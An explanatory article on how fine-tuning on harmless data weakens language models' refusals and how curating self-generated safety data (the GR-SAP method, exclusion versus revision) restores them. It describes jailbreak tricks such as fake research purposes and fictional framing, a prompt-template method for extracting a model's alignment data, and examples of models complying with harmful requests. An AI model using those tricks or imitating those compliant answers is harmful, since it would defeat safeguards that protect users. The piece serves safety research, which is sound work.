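# How the safety benefit of data curation depends on a model's starting safety

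## Fine-tuning, data curation and a model's starting safety

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to fit it for a particular job such as answering medical questions. Most chat models have already learned to refuse dangerous requests before fine-tuning begins. Further training can make a model refuse less reliably even when the new examples contain nothing harmful, so developers curate the data: they remove some examples, add others, and fix answers they don't want the model to imitate. Curation improves safety more in some models than in others. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) found that cleaning up one kind of training data cut harmful answers about tenfold in Meta's Llama 3 but changed almost nothing in OLMo 2, which gave very few harmful answers to begin with. Most of the evidence comes from open models of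 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Training a model to refuse

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers first set these numbers through pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text from an enormous collection. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it follows instructions poorly and has no particular habit of refusing requests.

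Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Each example pairs a prompt with the response that the developer wants, and training makes that response more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the weight change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the starting weights, sᵢ for the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the target response. A target with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, and a target with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore has most to gain from responses that the model currently rates as unlikely.

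Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Many then train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs, without a second model to predict choices. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists both among the methods that providers typically apply before release.

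Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of safety examples in the training data affects a model's safety in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions using 52,000 ordinary conversations, and mixed in varying numbers of safety examples, which were harmful requests paired with replies from Meta's safety-trained chat model. The model answered 63.33% of test requests harmfully with no safety examples, about 22% with 1,000, about 7% with 5,000, and 3.33% with the full set of some 7,700.

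### How harmless data weakens refusal

A business that fine-tunes such a model on its own data repeats the procedure with different examples. The sum above now includes only prompts from the new dataset and not the harmful requests that the model refused before, so the weight change that best fits the new task may alter the model's answers to those requests as a side effect.

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this happens in practice. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and measured the share of answers with the worst rating. Fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it somewhat less in both models.

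Work on newer models mostly agrees. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and harmfulness rose in every case. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tried 16 combinations of model and harmless dataset, and refusal fell in 15 of them. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The share of answers to harmful Korean prompts that were flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, though native speakers who read a sample found a smaller rise. The team detected no change in English.

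Fine-tuning can also lower a model's rate of harmful answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained several models on grade-school mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 5.11% to 6.93%, but Qwen3 4B's fell from 27.01% to 8.46%. Among the models that Hsiung and colleagues built, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate from 3.33% to 32.33% for the one with full safety training and lowered it from 63.33% to 55.33% for the one with no safety training. A model can lose only the refusals it has, so its starting safety affects the outcome of fine-tuning even without data curation.

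Researchers have not settled why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* collects several later proposals: safety training may affect little more than the first few tokens of a response, it may depend on a small share of the parameters, or the model may revert towards its pretrained state. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written, and training on these did far less harm. Since the training procedure was the same, the damage must come largely from the content or style of the datasets' original answers, which curation can change.

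### Where curation can act

Curation of fine-tuning data is a separate matter from pretraining filtering, which removes harmful text before the model first learns from it.

A developer who fine-tunes a model may handle two bodies of data. The first is the task data, which the developer can filter by removing examples according to a score or rule. The obvious rule is to remove whatever looks harmful, though tools vary widely in how much they catch. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 17 of 100 harmful instructions, while GPT-4, prompted as a judge, flagged all 100 of the examples containing them. But such a filter would remove almost nothing from Alpaca, and fine-tuning on Alpaca still degrades safety. A more ambitious rule removes examples that look innocent but degrade safety. When Hsiung and colleagues trained their best-protected model on 100 list-style questions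 from Alpaca, its harmful rate reached 69.67%, about twice the rate after training on all of Alpaca.

The second body is safety data, which pairs risky requests with safe responses. Developers add these examples to the task data, and the mixing ratio is their share of the total. In the mathematics runs of Fang and colleagues, a ratio of 0.1 over 7,168 examples gives about 717 safety examples and 6,451 task examples. Mixing puts harmful requests back into the sum in the formula above. This helps, but not always enough. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the original 5.5%.

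Safety data can come from a public dataset, from the data originally used to make the model safe (which companies rarely release), or from the model itself. Taking it from the model is a form of replay, which means mixing examples of a model's earlier behaviour into new training so that the model keeps that behaviour.

Safety data from any source may need its own curation before training, called post-processing. A filter drops requests that are garbled, repetitive or off-topic. A guard model, which is a classifier such as WildGuard or Llama Guard that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, checks each response. If it flags one, the developer can either drop the whole example (exclusion) or keep the request and substitute a safe response (revision).

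In an example from Fang and colleagues, Llama 3 produced a request for a vivid description of a murder scene, supposedly for a crime novel, and then agreed to write it. Exclusion would discard this pair, while revision would keep the request and attach a refusal. A request like this one is a hard example (Fang and colleagues say "difficult") for a model that currently answers it unsafely, and an easy example for a model that already answers it safely. The same request may therefore be hard for Llama 3 and easy for OLMo 2.

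### Measuring harm and refusal

Studies in this area often use four measures. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers, on a set of test prompts, that a guard model flags as unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful or adversarial requests that the model answers harmfully. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model declines. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers often test for it with XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones.

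Suppose a test set contains 160 harmful prompts and 40 harmless ones. The model refuses 112 of the harmful prompts, answers 16 harmfully and answers the remaining 32 safely. It also refuses 4 of the harmless prompts. If the guard model makes no mistakes, the harmful score is 16 out of 200, or 8%, and the ASR is 16 out of 160, or 10%. The refusal rate is 112 out of 160, or 70%, and the over-refusal rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. If the test set contained only harmful prompts, the harmful score and ASR would be equal.

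Because of the 32 safe answers, the harmful score cannot be calculated from the refusal rate. A model can answer safely without refusing, by explaining why a plan is dangerous, giving only general information, or pointing to a source of help. Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful can be common. Before its fine-tuning, Tiny Aya Global refused 71.1% of the harmful English prompts that Nikkumbh and colleagues gave it, and their guard model flagged 6.9% of its answers, which leaves at least 22% that were neither refusals nor flagged. Some answers in this group are merely useless. When asked about stealing controlled drugs, a clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned repeated a stock sentence about regulations.

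Harmfulness and compliance scores can move in opposite directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same answers for both harmfulness and compliance, the opposite of refusal. As they trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca from the first pass to the fifth, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall. Anyone comparing curation results across papers has to check which measure each paper used.

Over-refusal matters because the easiest way for a model to get a low harmful score is to refuse nearly everything. When Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed 47 of the original model's own refusals into training, five copies of each, the flagged rate in Korean was 6.2% in both runs they compare, against 15.5% and 18.9% without the refusals. But over-refusal in English was about 15%, up from 9.6% in the original model. Fang and colleagues measured harm and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so their results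 don't show whether their models refuse requests that some people would consider reasonable, such as the crime novelist's.

### The baseline safety profile

A model's baseline safety profile is how often, and on which kinds of request, it gives harmful answers before the intervention under study. An average hides the differences between kinds of request, which are visible in the starting harmful scores that Fang and colleagues report for four models, with WildGuard as the guard model.

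| Model | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | WildGuard test set | WildJailbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.33% | 0.20% | 0.41% | 1.45% | 0.60% |
| Llama 3 | 1.39% | 0.53% | 2.49% | 10.50% | 3.73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86% | 0.67% | 6.50% | 41.54% | 12.39% |
| Mistral | 31.38% | 35.20% | 19.70% | 62.74% | 37.25% |

Qwen2.5 looks slightly safer than Llama 3 on BeaverTails, but on WildJailbreak, whose prompts include attempts to trick a model out of refusing, it gives harmful answers about four times as often. Someone who tested only with BeaverTails would call Qwen2.5 safe and might conclude that it needed no curated safety data. OLMo 2 has a low rate of harmful answers on both benchmarks.

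A model's safety also varies by topic and language, and fine-tuning does not change it equally across them. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, after training on mathematics, was less harmful than the original model on one set of prompts and more harmful on another.

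A model's starting safety is also distinct from its fragility, which is how much its safety falls when someone fine-tunes it. Seth and colleagues tested two Llama models that began with almost equal refusal rates, 80.3% and 78.1%. After training on computer code, the first model's rate fell by 29.2 percentage points and the second's by 64.5. A low harmful score before fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee a low one afterwards.

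The question is whether a given curation step lowers the harmful score more in a model that started out less safe, when two models with different baseline profiles are each fine-tuned on the same task with and without that step. The answer can depend on whether the reduction is measured in absolute or relative terms. A fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 1% to 0.5% both halve the score, but the first prevents ten times as many harmful answers. If the gains do differ, the cause might be the starting level itself or something that accompanies it. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 come from different developers, who trained them on different data by different methods, so comparing them cannot by itself separate the effect of the starting level from the effects of fragility or the way each model learned to refuse.

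## The experiment on OLMo 2 and Llama 3

Fang and colleagues designed GR-SAP (Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation) for developers who want to mix a model's original safety data into fine-tuning but can't obtain it. The model generates substitute data by writing risky requests and answering them. The developer then cleans up the results and adds some of them to the task data. The contrast between OLMo 2 and Llama 3 comes from an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes.

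### How the model writes its own safety data

Chat models read conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, in which special markers show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers usually introduce these markers after pretraining, together with the examples that teach the model to chat and to refuse, so the model comes to associate the markers with those behaviors. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can end the prompt right after the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model write what the user might have asked.

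Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tried this on the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and searched that data for the closest match to each output. Many outputs were near copies of training examples. The team found these by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They estimated that comparing the texts character by character would have undercounted the copies at least tenfold, because a small change, such as different options in a multiple-choice question, lowers the similarity score even when the question is the same.

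Leaving the user's turn blank gives the developer no control over the topic, which makes it a poor way to collect safety data. An earlier method sets the topic through the system prompt, but OLMo 2 and Mistral don't have one. Fang and colleagues instead write a user message and the start of the model's reply. The message tells the model that it has refused a specific request that raised concerns about, say, theft, and asks it to repeat the request and explain why it refused. The supplied part of the reply ends just after an opening quotation mark, so the most natural continuation is the text of the request. They also remove any marker that would end the reply early.

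They repeated this for 38 subdomains of safety, ranging from terrorism and child abuse to copyright, environmental damage and political controversy. They drew 512 samples for each subdomain, which gave 19,456 candidate requests per model. They then sent each request to the same model as an ordinary user message and recorded its response.

The responses show how reliably each model refuses. In the human trafficking category, OLMo 2 wrote a request for ways to travel without detection, then refused it. Qwen2.5 refused its own request for a way to bypass the login of a cloud storage system. Mistral wrote a request for a passage ridiculing a specific person, then supplied one about a "Mr. Foolishman".

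Fang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for using this material in place of the original data. Suppose that the original safety data contains requests x with distribution D and responses y with distribution μ(y | x), while the model generates requests with distribution D̂ and responses with distribution P(y | x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Each example's probability is the probability of its request times the probability of its response, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence between the original and synthetic data splits into two parts:

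KL(original ‖ synthetic) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + average over x from D of KL(μ(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

The first part is small if the model writes the kinds of request that its safety training contained, and the second is small if it answers them as that training taught it to. The equation holds for any model, so it cannot establish that either part is small in practice. But it does show how a less safe model falls short as a source of safety data. If the model complies with requests that are refused in the original data, the second part grows, however realistic the requests are.

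Fang and colleagues could compare synthetic data with a model's original safety data for only one of the four models, OLMo 2. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, on samples of 10,000 examples. OLMo 2's synthetic requests scored 0.455, compared with an average of 0.293 for three public safety datasets, and its responses scored 0.646, compared with 0.244. By this measure, OLMo 2's synthetic data was fairly similar to its original safety data even before any post-processing.

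### Filtering and correcting the data

Post-processing begins with three filters on the requests. The first uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a request of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Garbled text tends to have a very high perplexity and repetitive text a very low one. Fang and colleagues calculated each request's perplexity with a small separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and discarded requests below the 5th percentile or above the 95th.

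The second filter removes near-duplicates by keeping only one of any two requests whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The third removes off-topic requests, defined as those with a similarity below 0.5 to the name of their subdomain. None of the three filters checks the model's response, so an unsafe answer to a clear, original and relevant request passes through all of them.

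WildGuard then checks the responses. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained this guard model on about 87,000 examples to judge separately whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. On one test of harmful responses, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 94.7 out of 100, against 91.3 for GPT-4. People also find it hard to judge whether a response is harmful. When three annotators labelled responses for the WildGuard test set, their agreement on harmfulness was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

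Fang and colleagues tried both excluding and revising the examples that WildGuard flagged. To revise an example, they repeated the request with a note that it was harmful and an instruction to refuse it, then replaced the unsafe response with the resulting refusal. The full GR-SAP method uses revision.

The last step was to mix the safety data into the task data at a ratio of 0.1, which Fang and colleagues chose after trying several. Even the largest training sets, with 10,240 examples, therefore contained only about 1,024 safety examples, a small fraction of those the model had generated.

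### The models, tasks and tests

The four models in the study have average starting harmful scores ranging from 0.60% for OLMo 2 to 37.25% for Mistral. Mistral's high score is unsurprising, since Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the company's 7B Instruct model as a quick demonstration without "any moderation mechanisms". Fang and colleagues also scored the four models with a second guard model, Llama Guard 3. The ranking was the same, but Mistral's average was much lower, at 23.60%.

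Each average gives equal weight to four sets of test prompts, but for three of the models most of the total comes from one set, *WildJailbreak*. To build it, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tricks that real users had tried on chatbots, such as claiming a research purpose or setting up a fictional scene, and used language models to rewrite plain harmful requests with two to seven of these tricks at a time. The test set has about 2,000 such requests and 250 harmless ones in the same style. It accounts for about 61% of OLMo 2's starting average, 70% of Llama 3's and 84% of Qwen2.5's, but only 42% of Mistral's, because Mistral also answers many plain requests harmfully. The WildGuard test set contains both harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some disguised. OLMo 2's original safety data includes training examples from both projects, which may make these two tests easier for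 it than for the other models.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on five tasks. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder, competition-style ones. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage; in WinoGrande, it chooses the right word to fill a gap; and in MedQA, it answers medical exam questions. None of these tasks is meant to teach anything harmful, but fine-tuning without safety data raised the average harmful score across the five tasks to 0.95% in OLMo 2, 6.28% in Llama 3 and 16.41% in Qwen2.5.

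### The ablation, step by step

Fang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on OLMo 2 and Llama 3, using the safety data from each stage of post-processing. They added the three request filters one at a time, then tried exclusion and revision separately on the filtered data. The table gives the average harmful score over the five tasks and the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between repeated runs.

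| Safety data in the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 6.28 ± 0.25 |
| Unprocessed | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 5.91 ± 0.72 |
| With perplexity filter | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 5.72 ± 0.80 |
| With duplicates also removed | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 6.24 ± 0.87 |
| With off-topic requests also removed | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 5.99 ± 0.93 |
| All three filters, then exclusion | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 4.99 ± 0.85 |
| All three filters, then revision | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.28 |

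The standard deviations are averages of the five tasks' standard deviations, so they show roughly how much the score for a single task varies. A mean over five tasks should vary less, so using these figures to judge the differences between rows is conservative.

The request filters had no detectable effect in either model. OLMo 2's score changed by at most 0.02 points from one filter to the next. Llama 3's changed by up to 0.52, but its standard deviation was at least 0.80 throughout. Scores on single tasks varied more. On GSM8K, Llama 3's score rose from 5.84% to 7.39% after duplicates were removed, then fell to 6.18% after off-topic requests were removed, with standard deviations between 1.35 and 1.86. Fang and colleagues call these changes a "safety drift" and take them as a sign that filtering requests is risky unless the responses are corrected too. Chance variation between runs would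 explain the changes equally well.

Exclusion may have helped Llama 3 slightly, but the evidence is at most suggestive. The overall score fell by 1.00 point, about one standard deviation. Scores fell on four of the five tasks and rose slightly on MATH.

Revision cut Llama 3's score from 5.99% to 0.58%, about a tenfold reduction and a drop several times the standard deviation. It worked on every task. The highest score with revision was 0.76%, on HellaSwag, while the lowest with any other version of the safety data was 4.53%. Exclusion and revision act on the same flagged examples, so most of the benefit must come from adding refusals rather than removing unsafe responses.

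The same step lowered OLMo 2's score from 0.57% to 0.50%, or 7 fewer harmful answers in every 10,000, compared with 541 fewer for Llama 3. The drop could still be real, since the score fell on all five tasks, by 0.05 to 0.09 points. But the five runs used safety data from the same source and the same test prompts, so they aren't independent confirmations. Compared with unprocessed data, the score was only 0.05 points lower, and on MedQA it was slightly higher. Of all the post-processing steps in both models, only revision in Llama 3 had an effect clearly larger than the variation between runs.

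Task performance changed little for either model. With revised instead of unprocessed data, Llama 3's accuracy was 0.88 points lower on GSM8K and 0.86 points higher on MedQA, with smaller changes on the other tasks. OLMo 2's accuracy changed by about half a point or less.

### How much came from replay and how much from revision

The ablation results can be used to divide the total improvement among adding the model's own data, filtering the requests and revising the responses. The paper doesn't give this breakdown, so the figures below are calculated from Fang and colleagues' published averages. A minus sign means the harmful score was higher after the step.

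| Step | OLMo 2: points (share) | Llama 3: points (share) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unprocessed replay | 0.40 (89%) | 0.37 (6%) |
| Filtering the requests | −0.02 (−4%) | −0.08 (−1%) |
| Revising unsafe responses | 0.07 (16%) | 5.41 (95%) |
| Total | 0.45 | 5.70 |

Unprocessed replay lowered the score by almost the same number of points in both models. This drop was most of the available improvement in OLMo 2 and eight times the standard deviation, but in Llama 3 it was only a small part of the available improvement and could not be distinguished from chance.

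Unprocessed replay undid all of the damage from fine-tuning in OLMo 2 but little of it in Llama 3. Fine-tuning had raised OLMo 2's harmful score from 0.60% to 0.95%, and unprocessed replay brought it down to 0.55%. Fine-tuning had raised Llama 3's score from 3.73% to 6.28%, and unprocessed replay brought it down to 5.91%. Only revision brought Llama 3's score below its starting level.

OLMo 2 therefore did benefit from safety data, and leaving that data out would give up most of the gain, but the data hardly needed correction. When Fang and colleagues mixed in OLMo 2's original safety data instead of synthetic data, the model's harmful score was 0.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Full GR-SAP reached 0.50%, and they suggest that the revised responses may be one reason for the advantage. But the unprocessed synthetic data had already reached 0.55%, so OLMo 2's unrevised answers did about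 as well as the original data.

Fang and colleagues tested revision only on requests that had passed all three filters, so they can't rule out that filtering makes revision more effective. Filtering alone had no measurable effect on either model, so the finding that safe models gain little applies to revision, not to "post-processing" in general.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) later found a similar gap between preserving a model's behaviour and correcting it. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row. Mistral started with an attack success rate of 52.1%. Training it to match its original output probabilities on a set of safety examples left the rate close to that, at 46.7%, while training it on supplied responses, mostly refusals, cut the rate to 1.0%. Llama 3 had less room to improve, and its rate fell from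 5.8% to 4.9% with the first method and 1.2% with the second. The supplied responses also raised Llama 3's over-refusal on XSTest from 4.8% to 24.9%, while matching the original probabilities barely changed it.

### The whole pipeline on four models

Fang and colleagues compared the full pipeline with fine-tuning on task data alone in all four models, but they did not run the step-by-step ablation on Qwen2.5 or Mistral.

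| Model | Starting harmful score | Reduction from full GR-SAP | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.45 points | 47% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 5.70 points | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 5.71 points | 35% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 31.86 points | 70% |

The safest model's harmful score fell by the fewest points, and the least safe model's fell by the most. The models in between did not follow this pattern. Qwen2.5 started with more than three times Llama 3's harmful score but improved by almost the same number of points. Relative improvement did not follow starting safety at all. Qwen2.5 improved the least, while OLMo 2's harmful score fell by nearly half even though it was already very low.

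Part of each reduction comes from preventing damage from fine-tuning, and the rest from making the model safer than it was at the start. Of Llama 3's 5.70-point reduction, 2.55 points cancel the rise caused by fine-tuning and 3.15 are an improvement on the starting score. For Qwen2.5, 4.02 points are prevention and 1.69 are improvement, which left its harmful score at 10.70%. For Mistral, roughly 8 points are prevention and 24 are improvement. A model's starting score does not directly indicate how much damage can be prevented, which depends on the model's fragility.

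Qwen2.5 may have improved only slightly because it fails mainly on disguised requests. Most of its harmful score comes from WildJailbreak, which contains such requests, and it is about as safe as Llama 3 on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. If the requests that Qwen2.5 writes for itself are mostly plain, like the cloud storage example, it will refuse most of them, and revision will have little to correct. This is a guess, because Fang and colleagues don't report how many responses WildGuard flagged for each model. If it is right, a model's average starting score is a poor guide to the value of revision, which depends instead on how the model answers the requests in its safety data.

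Fang and colleagues conclude that post-processing is necessary for models with higher risk profiles but yields "marginal returns for models that already demonstrate strong safety alignment". Their ablation supports this for revision in one model of each kind. It is unknown how much of the gain in Qwen2.5 and Mistral came from revision and how much from replay alone. Only results from those two models could have shown whether revision keeps getting more valuable as starting safety gets worse.

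## Why a model that already refuses has little to correct

Revision probably did little for OLMo 2 because OLMo 2 left little to revise. When a model writes its own safety data, every response that needs revising is one of the model's own failures, so

responses to revise = requests generated × the model's unsafe rate on those requests

A model that rarely fails has few failures to correct. It also learns less from a typical refusal, because training changes a model least where it already gives the response the developer wants.

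### How many responses there are to revise

Each model generated 19,456 requests, and Fang and colleagues report only that unsafe responses typically make up less than 10% of the data, so the two rates in the table below are illustrative. Their sampling rule fills half of the safety data with hard examples if enough are available. About 717 of the 7,168 examples in a mathematics run are safety examples, so the run needs about 358 hard ones.

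| | Unsafe rate of 0.5% | Unsafe rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to revise among 19,456 | 97 | 1,556 |
| Hard examples in the run, with balanced sampling | 97 | 358 |
| Their share of the safety data | 14% | 50% |
| Hard examples in the run, with random sampling | 4 | 57 |

To supply 358 hard examples, a model must answer at least 1.8% of its own requests unsafely. The threshold is higher in practice because filters first remove some of the requests. The perplexity filter alone discards a tenth of the pool.

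Balanced sampling widens the gap between safe and unsafe models. At an unsafe rate of 8%, it gives the run about six times as many corrected refusals as random sampling. Some of the tenfold improvement in Llama 3 may therefore come from using hard examples heavily. A run that combined revised responses with random sampling would show how much, but Fang and colleagues don't report one.

A model's harmful score on a benchmark is a poor guide to how often it responds unsafely to requests it generated itself. Mistral's average harmful score was 37.25%, far above the 10% that Fang and colleagues give as a typical upper limit for unsafe responses in the generated data. Their prompt may explain some of the difference, since it asks the model to repeat a request that it refused, which favours requests it would refuse again. The sampling settings would tend to raise the unsafe rate in the data, because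 the team generated the data with some randomness but tested the models on their most likely answers. A borderline request could therefore produce an unsafe response in the data even if the model would refuse it in a test.

More computing time could make up for a shortage of hard examples. Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU. At an unsafe rate of 0.5%, a developer would need about 71,600 requests to find 358 hard examples, or about 48 minutes at the same pace. The shortage explains why the standard recipe revises little in a safe model, but revising more would still be of little use, partly because there is less harm to remove. OLMo 2's harmful score was already down to 0.57% before revision, so even perfect revision could not have lowered it by more than 0.57 percentage points.

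### How much a refusal teaches

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the token that the developer wants, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of this loss with respect to z_y is −(1 − p_y), and the derivative with respect to the score of any other token i is pᵢ. Training therefore raises the wanted token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) both start from this result to design other losses.

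Suppose a refusal in the training data opens with the word "I". The gradient on that token's logit has a size of 0.01 if the model already gives the token a probability of 0.99, and 0.9, ninety times larger, if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. If the second model also gives "Sure" a probability of 0.85, the same example lowers the logit for "Sure" with a gradient of size 0.85. Most of the effect probably falls on the first few words, since even a model that seldom refuses can predict how a sentence beginning "I can't help with" is likely to continue.

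A large update is useful only if the target is right. Wang and colleagues point out that a target can have a low probability because the model has something to learn or because the data contains an error, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics while ignoring every target token with a probability below 0.2. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 6.49% with the ordinary loss to 10.33% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 22.67% to 38.16% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On puzzles unlike anything in the pretraining data, the ordinary loss worked better. Safety data can have the same problem. If a dataset pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, a model that would have refused gives that answer a low probability, so training strongly shifts the model toward giving it.

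Easy examples are still useful because the push from an example changes during training. If learning mathematics lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.99 to 0.7, the push back towards refusing grows from 0.01 to 0.3. An easy example therefore has little effect until something else makes the model less likely to refuse. This can happen early in training. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on GSM8K without safety data, its harmful score on WildJailbreak rose from 10.50% to 21.48% by step 3,000 and then only to 22.88% by step 7,000.

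Anchoring can explain why OLMo 2's unrevised answers protected it so well, even though they contained almost nothing new. A developer who dropped examples because the model already handles them would lose this protection.

### What exclusion leaves out

A simplified case shows how exclusion and revision differ. Suppose that a model responds to a harmful request in one of two ways, complying with probability u and refusing with probability 1 − u. The developer samples one response and trains on it. By the rule above, a refusal pushes the model towards refusing by u, and a compliant response pushes it away from refusing by 1 − u. The average push towards refusing is then

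- unprocessed data: (1 − u) × u − u × (1 − u) = 0
- exclusion: (1 − u) × u
- revision: u

With unprocessed data, the two pushes cancel exactly, so training a model on a fair sample of its own answers has no net effect. The sample matters only after the task data has moved the model, when it pulls the model back towards its original answers. In GR-SAP the pushes cancel only approximately, because the sampling settings favour more likely responses.

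| Chance that the model complies (u) | Push from exclusion | Push from revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Exclusion has the most effect on requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. It does little for requests that the model nearly always refuses, since these need little correction. It does equally little for requests that the model nearly always answers, which need the most correction, because there is hardly ever a safe response to keep. Revision supplies the missing refusals, and it has more effect the more often the model would otherwise answer.

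The difference between the two pushes is u², which is tiny when failures are rare and scattered. If Llama 3 had complied with every kind of harmful request 8% of the time, exclusion would have given a push of 0.074 and revision a push of 0.080. But Llama 3 improved far more with revision than with exclusion, which suggests that it regularly complied with particular kinds of harmful request. Balanced sampling would also have favoured revision, since exclusion leaves no hard examples to sample. The simplified case ignores any effect that learning to refuse one request has on others.

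Llama 3 wrote its own replacement refusals, so it could already refuse these requests when warned that they were harmful. Training taught it to refuse without the warning. Fang and colleagues can therefore argue that a model's starting safety does not limit their method. The method does depend on the guard model, WildGuard, to detect each unsafe response. Any response it misses stays in the data as an example to imitate.

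### Testing hard examples against easy ones

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models learn more from hard examples. They gave Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral harmful requests from Aegis, a public safety dataset. For each model, they put the requests it refused in an easy group and those it answered unsafely in a hard group. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the model on examples from one group or the other. In all three models, training on hard examples led to a lower attack success rate than training on easy ones.

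Because every example had the same response, differences in the quality of the refusals can't explain the result. But the requests differed, and those that a model answers unsafely may be more subtle or more varied than those it refuses, and might teach any model more. A stricter test would train two models on requests that are hard for one and easy for the other.

Dividing examples into two groups ignores how far each response is from a refusal, so Zhang and colleagues developed a continuous measure. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. They first recorded the hidden states for 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 paired with compliant answers, and averaged each set to get a refusal centre Cʳ and a compliance centre Cᶜ at every layer. For any request and response d, with hidden state h at layer l, the refusal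 score at that layer is

s_l(d) = cos(h_l(d), Cʳ_l) − cos(h_l(d), Cᶜ_l)

where cos is cosine similarity. Averaging over all layers gives an overall refusal score R(d). The safety adaptation score of an example compares the dataset's response to request x with the model's own:

safety adaptation score = R(x, dataset's response) − R(x, model's own response)

A high score means the dataset's response is much more like a refusal than what the model would have written. Developers then train on the examples with the highest scores.

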